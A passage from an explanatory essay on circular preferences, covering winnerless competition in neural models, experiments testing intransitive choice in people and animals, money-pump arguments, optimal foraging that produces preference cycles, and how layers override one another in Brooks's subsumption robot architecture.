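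They also proved that a suitable small disturbance turns the chain into a regular cycle that visits the same states in the same order. This makes the sequence reliable enough to carry information. In the locust, for example, different smells make the same neurons fire in different patterns over time. In their model, a smell changes how strongly the neurons inhibit each other, which changes the sequence.

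The best experimental case comes from *Clione limacina*, a blind marine mollusc that hunts another mollusc. It usually swims with its head up, and it senses its orientation with two statocysts, hollow spheres that each contain a small stone. The stone presses on whichever receptor neuron in the wall is lowest. When *Clione* detects prey, it swims in irregular loops that continue even after the prey is removed.

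*Winnerless competition between sensory neurons generates chaos* (Varona, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2002) suggested that the statocyst itself produces these irregular movements. A neuron that becomes active during hunting excites all the receptors at once, which makes them compete. The model had six receptors in two triangles, with strong inhibition around each triangle and weaker links between them. The receptors became active in a constant order but for irregular lengths of time, and calculations showed that the pattern was chaotic. Recordings had found unequal inhibition in about 30% of receptor pairs, and Varona and colleagues guessed at a wiring that fitted this.

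Latorre, Levi and Varona (2013), in *Transformation of Context-dependent Sensory Dynamics into Motor Behavior*, tested the idea on isolated nervous systems. They added physostigmine, a drug that makes the nervous system produce the signals for hunting. The receptors fired in irregular alternation, which a rolling stone could not have caused because there was no body to move. The researchers then built a model with more realistic neurons. In the model, only one receptor fired when the stone pressed on it, as in ordinary swimming, but the same network switched irregularly among all six receptors when the hunting neuron excited them all.

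The model also suggests how the rest of the nervous system could use such irregular signals. Particular sequences of receptor activity recurred, and they usually had the same effect on the neurons that drive the wings. In one simulation, a sequence occurred 74 times and led to the same response 71 times.

The recordings give good evidence that the receptors take turns being active, but only the model shows that a circle of inhibition can cause this. *Clione*'s receptors also represent directions in which its body might be tilted, not goals it might pursue. To find a circle like McCulloch's, an experimenter would have to excite the receptors two at a time and see whether the first silences the second, the second silences the third, and the third silences the first. Still, if the model is right, *Clione* supports McCulloch's view that there is nothing wrong with an animal wired this way, because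 a circuit that never settles on a direction is useful for searching in the dark.

Seeing neurons take turns does not establish winnerless competition. *Modeling sequential cognitive states via population level cortical dynamics* (2026) uses winnerless competition to describe sequences of cortical activity, but lists other mechanisms that could produce them, including noise that pushes a circuit from one stable state into another. *Heteroclinic networks in an ensemble of generalized Lotka-Volterra elements* (2025) extends the theory by showing that four competitors can have several such cycles joined together, giving more than one possible route.

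### Why equal inhibition settles

A circuit of this kind cannot keep switching if the inhibition in every pair is equally strong in both directions. To see why, let *x*ᵢ be the activity of competitor *i* and ρᵢⱼ the strength with which *j* inhibits *i*, with ρᵢᵢ = 1. The equations above then take the form

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(1 − Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ).

Define the quantity

*E* = −Σᵢ *x*ᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ.

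If ρᵢⱼ = ρⱼᵢ for every pair, *E* changes at the rate

d*E*/d*t* = −Σᵢ *x*ᵢ(1 − Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)².

Activities are never negative, so *E* can only fall or stay the same, and it stays the same only when all the activities have stopped changing. The circuit therefore cannot return to a state it has left, because *E* would have to rise. Physicists call a quantity like *E* an energy function, by analogy with a ball rolling downhill. Afraimovich and colleagues describe where such a circuit ends up when all the competitors inhibit each other with the same strength ρ. If ρ is below 1, they all stay partly active. If ρ is above 1, one competitor silences the rest, and the circuit's starting state determines which one.

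This argument fails when inhibition is unequal. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) assigns each neuron in such a network its own energy. The network then works like a game in which each player is a neuron lowering its own energy, and a change that lowers one neuron's energy can raise another's.

An energy function ranks a circuit's states much as a scale of value ranks options, but only under one fixed set of offers, whereas a scale of value has to cover choices from different sets. Dehghani points out that behaviour which always descends a single energy function cannot go in a circle. This rules out endless switching while the offers stay the same, but preferences can still be circular, because a new set of offers changes the input to the circuit and can change its energy function too. For example, McCulloch's net settles every time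 it has two options, and its choices still form a circle.

### Circular wiring and circular choice

A net can have circular preferences without containing an internal loop. One example is the version of McCulloch's net in which sensory neurons send the vetoes. All its connections run from sensory neurons to motor neurons, so a signal can return to where it started only through the outside world.

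Dehghani shows that on/off neurons without internal loops can in fact produce any finite table of choices. The method is to have one neuron recognise each combination of offers that should lead to a given act, and to connect all of these to the motor neuron for that act. The number of neurons can grow exponentially with the number of options, but for three options it is small. For instance, ten neurons are enough for an animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and takes A when all three are on offer:

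- Three sensory neurons, *a*, *b* and *c*, report the offers.
- Three relay neurons pass these signals on, with *c* vetoing the relay for A, *a* the relay for B and *b* the relay for C.
- One neuron fires only when *a*, *b* and *c* are all active.
- Three motor neurons produce the acts. Each fires when its relay does, and the one for A also fires when the neuron that detects all three offers does.

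If that detector were connected to the motor neuron for B instead, the animal would choose B when offered all three options, but its choices between any two would stay the same. So, as with McCulloch's three voters, an observer can't infer a ring of inhibition from circular choices.

A ring of inhibition does not guarantee circular preferences. In May and Leonard's model with α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, C inhibits A with strength 1.3 and A inhibits C with strength 0.8. If we swap these two numbers and leave the other four alone, the ring is intact because A still inhibits B, B inhibits C and C inhibits A. But C now inhibits A too weakly to stop it from winning. A beats both B and C, B beats C, and A wins when all three compete, which is an ordinary ranking. A wiring diagram that showed only which circuits inhibit which would look the same before and after the swap.

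## Do animals and people have circular preferences, and are they mistakes?

Circular wiring and circular choices can each occur without the other, so the only way to find out whether an animal has circular preferences is to watch it choose. One round of choices is weak evidence, because random choices also produce circles. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair of ten options will produce circles in about 30 of the 120 possible sets of three.

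The number of circles is also a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe preferences that follow a ranking of 102 options except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one circle of three if the two options are two places apart in the ranking, but a hundred such circles if they are the top and bottom options.

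### Two tests for a circle

Experimenters therefore offer each pair many times and compare how often each option is chosen. Let P(A,B) be the probability that someone offered A and B chooses A. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) defines a person's preferred option as the one they choose more than half the time. The corresponding condition for transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, is that if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least ½, then P(A,C) is too.

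People can break this condition without ever having a circular preference. Regenwetter and his colleagues imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the places are ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. She therefore picks A over B on Mondays and Fridays, B over C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C over A on Wednesdays and Fridays. She makes each of these choices two thirds of the time, and together they form a circle, although her ranking on each day has none. McCulloch's three voters produced a circle in the same way, except that the rankings differed between people instead of between days.

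A different condition allows for this kind of switching. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking makes at most two of them true, because all three would be a circle. It also makes at least one true, because if all three were false there would be a circle in the other direction. So however someone switches between rankings,

1 ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

The academic's frequencies add up to exactly 2, so they don't exceed the upper limit. This limit is called the triangle inequality, and researchers usually write it in the equivalent form P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

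Another academic in the same example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so switching between rankings cannot produce them. To satisfy the inequality, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. He might still have a fixed ranking ABC and make mistakes on 10% of the trials with each of the first two pairs and 30% with the third. A violation of the triangle inequality therefore proves a circular preference only if mistakes are rare or the experimenter can estimate them.

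Passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are transitive, either. Suppose someone follows a circular preference, A over B over C over A, a third of the time and tosses a coin the rest of the time. They choose A over B with probability ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔, and likewise B over C and C over A. The academic who never had a circular preference chooses with the same frequencies, so no test that uses only frequencies can tell the two apart.

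The triangle inequality also applies only if the chooser is in the same mixture of states for every pair. If the student asked about A and B only on Mondays, about B and C only on Wednesdays, and about C and A only on Fridays, the sum would be 3, a perfectly circular preference. An experimenter who tests a hungry animal on one pair and a well-fed animal on another can make the same mistake.

### Marriage partners and gambles

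May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people have circular preferences when they judge options by several criteria. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. From best to worst, the partners ranked X, Y, Z in intelligence; Y, Z, X in beauty; and Z, X, Y in wealth. Anyone who picks whichever partner is better on two of the three qualities will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

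Seventeen students did so, and all their circles ran in the direction May predicted, which would rarely happen by chance. If all 62 students had tossed coins, there would have been about as many circles (15 or 16), but about half would have run the other way. The "vote" here is among qualities within a single choice instead of among different days, so if these students really did choose this way, their preferences were circular at that moment.

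May's students made each choice only once, so nobody knows whether they would have repeated their circles. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose reported an experiment in which 74 students judged which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, then did it again two months later. He found 341 circles the first time and 336 the second, but fewer than 10% of the first set recurred, and those involved crimes that the students had ranked close together. Rose attributed nearly all of the circles to carelessness and to having to choose between crimes that seemed equally serious.

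Tversky set out to produce circular preferences that people would repeat. He started from a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder, in which a person compares options on the most important quality and uses another quality if the difference is too small to matter. For example, an employer who cares most about intelligence might ignore differences of up to 3 IQ points because the tests are unreliable. Three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because the third's IQ is 6 points higher.

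Tversky's main experiment used five gambles. Gamble *a* offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. At each step from *a* to *e*, the chance rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so *e* offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win. He expected people to take the bigger prize when choosing between neighbours and the better odds when choosing between *a* and *e*.

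Tversky gave a short version of the task to 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair 20 times. One took *a* over *b* on 75% of trials, *b* over *c* on 85%, *c* over *d* on 80% and *d* over *e* on 85%, but took *e* over *a* on 85%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and five of these violations were statistically significant by Tversky's test. In an interview afterwards, one participant described roughly the rule Tversky had in mind, but did not think it would lead to circular choices.

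Whether people showed circular preferences depended heavily on the design of the experiment. Tversky gave the screening task to 36 other students with several sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 showed the circular pattern. When he doubled the differences between the chances of winning, making them harder to ignore, only six did.

### Do people circle or switch?

Regenwetter and his colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data using the triangle inequality. The participant described above chose *a* over *c* on 70% of trials, *c* over *e* on 60% and *e* over *a* on 85%. These proportions add up to 2.15, which exceeds the limit by 0.15, or only three choices out of 20 on one pair. Their test of all this participant's choices together gave a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily have produced the violations. Only one of the eight participants violated the inequality significantly. They also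 point out that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne had found an error in Tversky's own statistical test. With the correct test, only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity that Tversky reported was significant.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Each student again chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair, with unrelated gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Only two of the 54 sets of results violated the triangle inequality significantly, and chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% level. Still, both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, so that student may well have had circular preferences.

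The experiment is good evidence that most people do not have strong, stable circular preferences, even among gambles designed to produce them, but it is weaker evidence against occasional ones. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations, but Regenwetter and colleagues drew those violations evenly from all the frequencies that break the inequality. Someone who used Tversky's rule only part of the time might break the inequality slightly or not at all. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of circular preferences might also fit their data.

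Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected to the assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice. In his approach, a person has a true set of preferences, which may change between sessions, and sometimes makes mistakes in expressing it. It is therefore important to look at whole patterns of answers as well as the frequency for each pair, because repeated patterns can distinguish people whose frequencies are the same. When all three pairs are presented twice in one session, someone who tosses a coin for each choice will give the same particular circle both times only once in 64 attempts on average, while someone whose true preferences are circular will do so often.

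But Birnbaum's own experiments mostly went against circular preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used gambles like Tversky's and found that few participants seemed to be intransitive. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder. By contrast, Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people who violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people who merely switch between rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity.

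In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. Models with transitive preferences explained their choices better than models that allowed circles. May's question was similar, but he had arranged the potential partners' qualities to make a circle likely.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around a mathematical paradox. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: A pays 2, 4 or 9 pounds, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 pounds on average. But A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of B against C and of C against A. Anyone who always chooses the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna found that circles could be the most common pattern in their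 experiment. Birnbaum later argued that switching and mistakes together could also explain these results.

### Using the speed of choices

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to settle the argument by timing people. When two options differ a lot in value to someone, the person chooses faster and makes fewer mistakes. A choice that goes against the person's real preference therefore tends to be slow. The researchers proved that, under this assumption, someone prefers A to B if

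P(A,B) × F_AB(*t*) ≥ P(B,A) × F_BA(*t*) for every time *t*,

with a strict inequality for at least one *t*. Here F_AB(*t*) is the share of choices of A over B that took no longer than *t*, and F_BA(*t*) is the same for choices of B over A. In other words, whatever deadline we set, the person has chosen A within the deadline at least as often as B.

This rule can handle the academic who switches between rankings. Suppose she takes two seconds to choose between neighbours in that day's ranking, but only one second to choose between the first and the last. On Mondays and Fridays, she picks A over B slowly, because they are neighbours. On Wednesdays, when the ranking is BCA, she picks B over A quickly. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, she has only chosen B, so she doesn't count as preferring A under this rule, even though she chooses A two thirds of the time overall.

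Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the rule to two earlier lottery experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. Of the possible cycles in which the rule revealed a preference for every pair, on average 19% were circular in the first experiment and 14% in the second. In the most common kind, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but not the same trade-offs combined. For instance, someone would repeatedly give up a little money for slightly better odds, then give up much better odds for a lot more money. This is the reverse of Tversky's circle, so even if these preferences are real, his rule does not explain them.

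They conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can account for these circular preferences. That conclusion depends on speed being a reliable guide to the strength of a preference. If the academic took the same time over every choice, the rule would wrongly classify her preferences as circular. The proof also applies to true probabilities, which the experimenters had to estimate from a limited number of choices. In one of their examples, someone counts as preferring a lottery by the rule after choosing it 11 times out of 20. A fair coin tossed 20 times has a 41% chance of landing heads at least 11 times, so some of the reported circular preferences could be due to chance. The study makes it more likely that some people have circular preferences about lotteries, but the percentages are probably not exact.

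### Bees, jays, fish, flies and worms

Animals are harder to test because each reward can change how hungry they are. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) showed this with starlings in *State-dependent decisions cause apparent violations of rationality in animal choice*. Adding a poor third option changed how the birds chose between the other two, which looked irrational. But this happened only when the third option also changed how well fed the birds were.

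Two experiments are the standard examples of circular preference in animals. Shafir (1994) let honeybees choose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and reward, and reported intransitive preferences. Waite (2001) offered gray jays one, two or three raisins, with the larger amounts further inside a tube, where a bird might feel less safe. The birds tended to take one raisin over two and two over three, but not one over three. This resembles Tversky's result, because one extra raisin did not seem worth a small extra risk, while two extra raisins were worth a larger one.

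Regenwetter and his colleagues criticise both experimenters for testing one expected circle pair by pair instead of testing all of an animal's choices together. They did not reanalyse Shafir's data. When they applied their own test to Waite's data, four of the 12 jays still violated the triangle inequality significantly, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Waite had also not selected his birds for being likely to choose in circles. The jays are therefore the best evidence for circular preference in animals. If the four birds were equally hungry and equally wary for all three pairs, switching between rankings cannot explain their choices, though unequal error rates still could.

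Other animals look mostly transitive. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive and consistent with a self-referent directional preference*, researchers showed 40 female fish every pair from a set of three males and measured how long each female spent in front of each male. Thirty-six were transitive, compared with 30 expected by chance. The other four had circular preferences that were as strong as the transitive females' preferences. But each female saw each pair only once, and 16 females choosing at random would, on average, produce four circular results.

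Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, gave male flies a choice between females from ten inbred lines. They tested all 45 pairs of lines and found that 95% of the sets of three lines were transitive, compared with the 75% expected by chance. A repeat of the experiment gave the same figure, and the figure for males of a different strain was 99%. Males tested in the dark and males of a blind mutant strain showed no circular preferences.

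Each male chose only once, so these figures describe what most males do. They rule out a strong circular preference that the males share, but individual males could still have circular preferences that differ from one another. The word "adaptive" in the title also needs qualification. Males tended to mate with females from the more fertile lines, but this was significant only after the researchers left out one very fertile but unpopular line. The females' willingness to mate also mattered. When the researchers corrected for it statistically, 88% of the sets of three were still transitive, but the males' preferences no longer had any relation to the number of offspring.

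Two studies of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, seem to contradict each other. In the first, *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen and colleagues (2023) let worms feed on two kinds of bacteria and varied how much of each was available, as a shop might vary its prices. The worms' choices passed a standard economic test for a consistent scale of value. But economists have proved that, with only two goods, choices can form a circle only if two of them directly contradict each other. This experiment therefore could not have found a circle of McCulloch's kind, in which every pair of choices is consistent but the whole set is circular.

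The other study, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019), tested which of several attractive chemicals worms move towards, and found violations of transitivity. It traced these to individual sensory neurons, in which one chemical can alter the response to another. The study measured the choices of groups of worms, so the circular preferences might come from combining worms with different rankings. This is less of a concern than with most animals, because the worms were genetically identical and had grown up under the same conditions. The two studies are compatible, because an animal can have a scale of value for amounts of food and none for smells.

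An animal can also have a circular tendency when its choices are transitive. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov divide the strength of each preference into a part that fits a scale and a part that goes in a circle. Suppose A, B and C are one step apart on a scale, with steps of size α, and the circular part has size β. A beats B and B beats C by α + β each, while A's advantage over C is 2α − β. The choices are circular only if β is more than twice α. If β is smaller, the animal chooses as if it had a simple ranking, although the differences do not add up as they would on a scale. The ring of inhibition with one weak connection was a similar case.

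### Can a trader exploit circular preferences?

The best-known argument that circular preferences are mistakes is the "money pump". Suppose Maria prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cake, and a cake to an apple, and would pay more than 10p each time to swap for the one she prefers. She has a cake. A trader offers her a banana in exchange for the cake and 10p, and she accepts. For another 10p she swaps the banana for an apple, and for another 10p she swaps the apple for a cake. She now has the cake she started with and is 30p poorer, and the trader can start again.

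One reply is that Maria would not make all the trades if she knew which offers were coming. She can work out that she would pay to swap the apple for the cake if she had the apple. Taking the apple therefore means ending up with the cake, and she prefers the banana to the cake. So she stops after the first trade, having paid 10p for a swap she wanted.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length treatment of the subject, defends the argument with a version that catches people who look ahead. Suppose Maria has nothing, and the trader tells her his plan in advance:

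1. She can buy an apple for 10p, or wait.
2. If she waits, she can have a banana for free, or wait again.
3. If she waits again, she can choose between a free apple and a free cake.

Maria knows that she would choose the cake at step 3, so at step 2 she would take the banana, which she prefers to the cake. At step 1, she is in effect choosing between an apple for 10p and a free banana. She prefers the apple even at that price, so she pays 10p for an apple that she could have had for free at step 3.

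Maria could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to wait for the free apple and sticking to that decision. But at step 3, she would have to turn down a cake she prefers to the apple. Defenders of the money pump argument think it is irrational to act against one's current preference, while others think it is rational to keep to a good plan. The argument is strongest against someone who treats every choice as a fresh comparison between two options.

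Klimenko (2015) points out in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* that pairwise preferences do not have to determine what someone chooses from a larger set. He suggests scoring each option by its average advantage over everything in the set. Suppose Maria prefers the apple to the banana with strength 3, the banana to the cake with strength 2, and the cake to the apple with strength 1. When all three are available, the apple scores (3 − 1)/3 = ⅔, and the banana and the cake each score −⅓, so she takes the apple. If she treats the trader's whole plan as one choice from three, she waits for the free apple.

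This also answers the related objection that someone with circular preferences will be paralysed when facing more than two options, which *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) describes. One version of McCulloch's six-neuron net does freeze in this situation, but the ten-neuron net in the previous section has the same pairwise preferences and takes A. If all the preferences are equally strong, Klimenko's scores are tied, but people with ordinary rankings also face ties.

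A trader can also exploit someone whose preferences are never circular. The academic who switches between rankings would pay to swap C for B on a Wednesday, B for A on a Monday, and A for C on a Friday, losing money just as Maria does. Both are vulnerable because they ignore their own future choices.

An animal with circular preferences can lose energy much as a person with them can lose money to a trader. A bird that flies from patch C to patch B, then to A, and then back to C has spent energy on three flights and gained nothing. If food patches were like this, natural selection should work against circular preferences. But choosing in a circle is sometimes the best way to survive, and selection can then favour it.

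### When a circle is the best choice

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed this for foraging animals in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*. The following example is simpler than their model, but it shows how an option an animal rejects today can matter if it is still available tomorrow.

A bird needs at least three units of food over two days to survive. It can visit one patch a day, choosing between the same two of three possible patches on both days. Patch A gives one unit 90% of the time and two units 10% of the time. Patch B gives two units 80% of the time and otherwise nothing. Patch C gives three units 30% of the time and otherwise nothing.

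Suppose A and B are available. If the bird starts at A, it gets two units with probability 0.1 and can then return to A for the third. Otherwise it gets one unit, and its best option is to try B, which provides the other two with probability 0.8. Its chance of survival is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If it starts at B, it gets two units with probability 0.8 and can then get the third from A, which always provides at least one. If B gives nothing, the bird dies, because neither patch can provide three units in one day. Starting at B therefore gives it a 0.80 chance of survival, so it should start at A.

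The same method gives the other two pairs:

| Patches available | Survival if the bird starts at the first | Survival if it starts at the second | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 82% | 80% | A |
| B and C | 70% | 51% | B |
| C and A | 51% | 37% | C |

The best choices form a circle, although the bird is in the same condition each time and makes no mistakes. C is a long shot that the bird can try again the next day, so it is worth trying first when the alternative is A. B is better than C because it is much more reliable, and C remains available if B fails. A is slightly better than B because it sometimes gives an extra unit, and B can usually supply the rest.

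An animal that evolved in such conditions may keep choosing this way in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides what is available next. Its choices could then be circular and no longer useful. Discussing this kind of theory, Arbuthnott and colleagues similarly say that natural selection favours rules that work in the environment where a population evolved, and that these rules can produce intransitive choices.

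Tsetsos and colleagues (2016) found in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that noise inside the brain can also make circular choices worthwhile. They showed people two options at a time, each as a stream of values, and asked which was better overall. At each moment, people gave less weight to the lower of the two values, which the researchers call "selective integration".

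Suppose three options have the value sequences A = (3, 2, 1), B = (2, 1, 3) and C = (1, 3, 2). Each adds up to 6. If someone comparing A and B halves the lower value at each moment, A gets 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 and B gets 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A, each by 5.5 to 4.5. Tsetsos and colleagues tested options that had equal totals but beat one another in a circle like this, and found that people's choices violated weak stochastic transitivity.

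Discarding information in this way makes the totals differ more. If one option has the values (5, 4, 3) and another has (4, 3, 4), the true totals are 12 and 11, but selective integration gives 10.5 and 7.5. Random noise that disturbs the totals just before the decision is much less likely to reverse a difference of 3 than a difference of 1. The drawback is that selective integration can favour an option that is often slightly ahead over one that is occasionally far ahead. For example, it gives (3, 4, 4) a total of 9.5 and (6, 3, 3) a total of 9, although the true totals are 11 and 12. With enough noise at the final stage, the benefit outweighs this drawback. The researchers found that people with more noise of this kind relied more on selective integration.

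Few experiments have found circular preferences regular enough to deserve McCulloch's phrase "consistency of a higher order", but the bird in the example would have them, and its choices would not be mistakes. McCulloch also concluded that such an animal has no common scale of value, but the bird is a counterexample. We can't predict where it will start by assigning a number to each of the three patches, but a single number, its chance of survival, predicts every choice once we count what it can do the next day. An observer who recorded only its choices would find a perfect circle, and would be wrong to conclude that they serve no single end.

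## How do layers override each other in Brooks's subsumption architecture?

A robot's wiring diagram shows how its goals are connected, whereas an observer who sees only an animal's choices has to guess. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a robot that avoided obstacles, wandered and explored with no part in overall control. Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986).

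Most robot builders at the time arranged their programs in a row. One program read the sensors, the next built a model of the room, another made a plan, and the last carried it out. Such a robot can do nothing until every program in the row exists. Brooks divided the work by task instead, into eight "levels of competence":

- Level 0: avoid contact with objects.
- Level 1: wander without hitting anything.
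- Level 2: explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes.
- Level 4: notice changes in the surroundings.
- Levels 5 to 7: reason about particular objects, plan changes to the world, and predict how objects will behave.

Brooks built a layer of control for level 0, debugged it, and never altered it again. He then added a layer for level 1 on top, which could read the signals inside level 0 and replace some of them. By 1986 he had finished levels 0 and 1 and had a working version of level 2.

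### Modules and wires

Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages. Each module is a finite state machine, so it is always in one of a few states and moves between them by fixed rules. In some states it sends a message or updates a stored value, and in others it tests a condition or waits for input. Brooks never needed more than sixteen states for a module. The modules run at their own pace and share no memory. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message replaces one the module hasn't read yet, which Brooks says happens quite often.

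One module can override another in two ways. In suppression, an extra wire connects to a module's input, and a message on that wire replaces the module's usual input for a set time. In inhibition, the extra wire connects to a module's output, and a message on it blocks that output for a set time.

In both cases the overridden module keeps running, and its messages get through again when the override expires. So if a later layer crashes or takes too long, the earlier layers automatically regain control of the robot.

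Inhibition is pure dominance, like the vetoes in McCulloch's net. Suppression also changes the receiving module's reference, which is the value that module works towards. The suppressing module uses the same message to dominate the usual source and set this reference.

### A trip across the laboratory

Suppose the robot is standing in an open space with only level 0 connected. Twelve sonar sensors measure the distance to nearby objects. A module called Feelforce treats each object as a force pushing the robot away, four times as strong at half the distance, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to Turn, which rotates the robot and then passes the command to Forward. Collide sends Forward a halt signal if something is directly ahead. The robot stays where it is until something approaches, and Brooks found that two people could herd it through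 a doorway.

With level 1 added, Wander produces a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid combines this heading with the total push from Feelforce to produce a direction close to the heading but bent away from obstacles. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn.

Level 2 starts when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. Whenlook inhibits Wander so that the robot doesn't move away while it looks for a destination. Brooks had intended to use two cameras to choose the destination, but the vision program wasn't ready, so a sonar program chose it, usually picking the most distant point in the room. Pathplan then sends Avoid a heading, which suppresses any heading from Wander.

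If someone now steps into the robot's way, Avoid adds a push away from that person to Pathplan's heading, and the robot goes around them. If they step right in front of it, Collide stops it. Another module tracks how far the robot has actually moved, and Pathplan uses this to correct the heading. Once the robot is near its target, Pathplan stops sending, its suppression of Wander's headings runs out, and they reach Avoid again.

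| Signal | Where it acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid's command (level 1) | Input of Turn | Replaces Runaway's command (level 0) |
| Pathplan's heading (level 2) | Input of Avoid | Replaces Wander's heading (level 1) |
| Whenlook's signal (level 2) | Output of Wander | Blocks Wander's heading (level 1) |
| Collide's halt message (level 0) | Halt input of Forward | Stops a forward movement, whichever layer started it |

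Brooks (1985), in a memo also called *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, showed the design only in simulation. The 1986 robot spent several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly.

### Which layer wins?

In Brooks's 1986 paper, every suppressing or inhibiting wire between layers runs from a later layer to an earlier one. For example, when Avoid, in the later layer, and Runaway, in the earlier one, both send Turn a command, Turn receives Avoid's. Some later accounts of subsumption contradict this, saying that the lowest layer always takes priority.

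The mistake is understandable because the robot behaves as if avoiding obstacles came first. One reason is that the later layers also take obstacles into account. Avoid uses the same total push as Runaway, so its command already leads away from danger. The other reason is that no later layer has a wire that can block the halt message, even though it is an ordinary message rather than a suppression. Turn also ignores new commands until the current movement is over, so only a halt message can interrupt the robot once it is rolling forward.

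The order of dominance, from highest to lowest, is therefore halting, exploring, wandering and running away. The lowest layer contains both halting and running away.

### Is it a heterarchy?

Brooks's architecture is a heterarchy by Bechtel and Bich's definition, because it has several controllers with no common superior. The exploring layer, level 2, can override wandering but can't cancel a halt, and no module contains a goal for the robot as a whole. Brooks describes the modules as "each busy with their own solipsist world". The architecture isn't a heterarchy by McCulloch's definition, because the order in which its layers override each other contains no circle.

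Reference-setting runs in a circle in this robot, even though dominance does not. Brooks reports that when the sonars were wrong, the robot sometimes picked a target on the far side of a wall. It drove up to the wall until the pull of the target and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. Avoid ignores very small movements, so it sent no command, and the robot stopped. After a few seconds Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new target. Pathplan had been setting the heading that Avoid worked towards, and now Avoid's lack of output had led to a new target for Pathplan. The two modules can therefore change each other's references. Part of the circle between them runs through the wheels and the floor, like one of McCulloch's dromes.

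Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999) report in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* that some neuroscientists take feedback from lower to higher levels as evidence of heterarchy in the brain. In that sense, Brooks's robot is also a heterarchy. Prescott and his colleagues prefer the neutral word "layered".

### Closing the circle

One extra wire would give the robot circular dominance. It would run upwards, from Runaway to the output of Pathplan, and inhibit it. Imagine that an experimenter places an obstacle close enough to trigger Runaway, and connects only two of the three behaviours at a time:

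- With exploring and wandering connected, Pathplan's heading replaces Wander's, and the robot explores.
- With wandering and running away connected, Avoid's command replaces Runaway's, and the robot wanders.
- With running away and exploring connected, Runaway blocks Pathplan. Avoid has no heading to work on and sends nothing, so Runaway's command reaches Turn, and the robot runs away.

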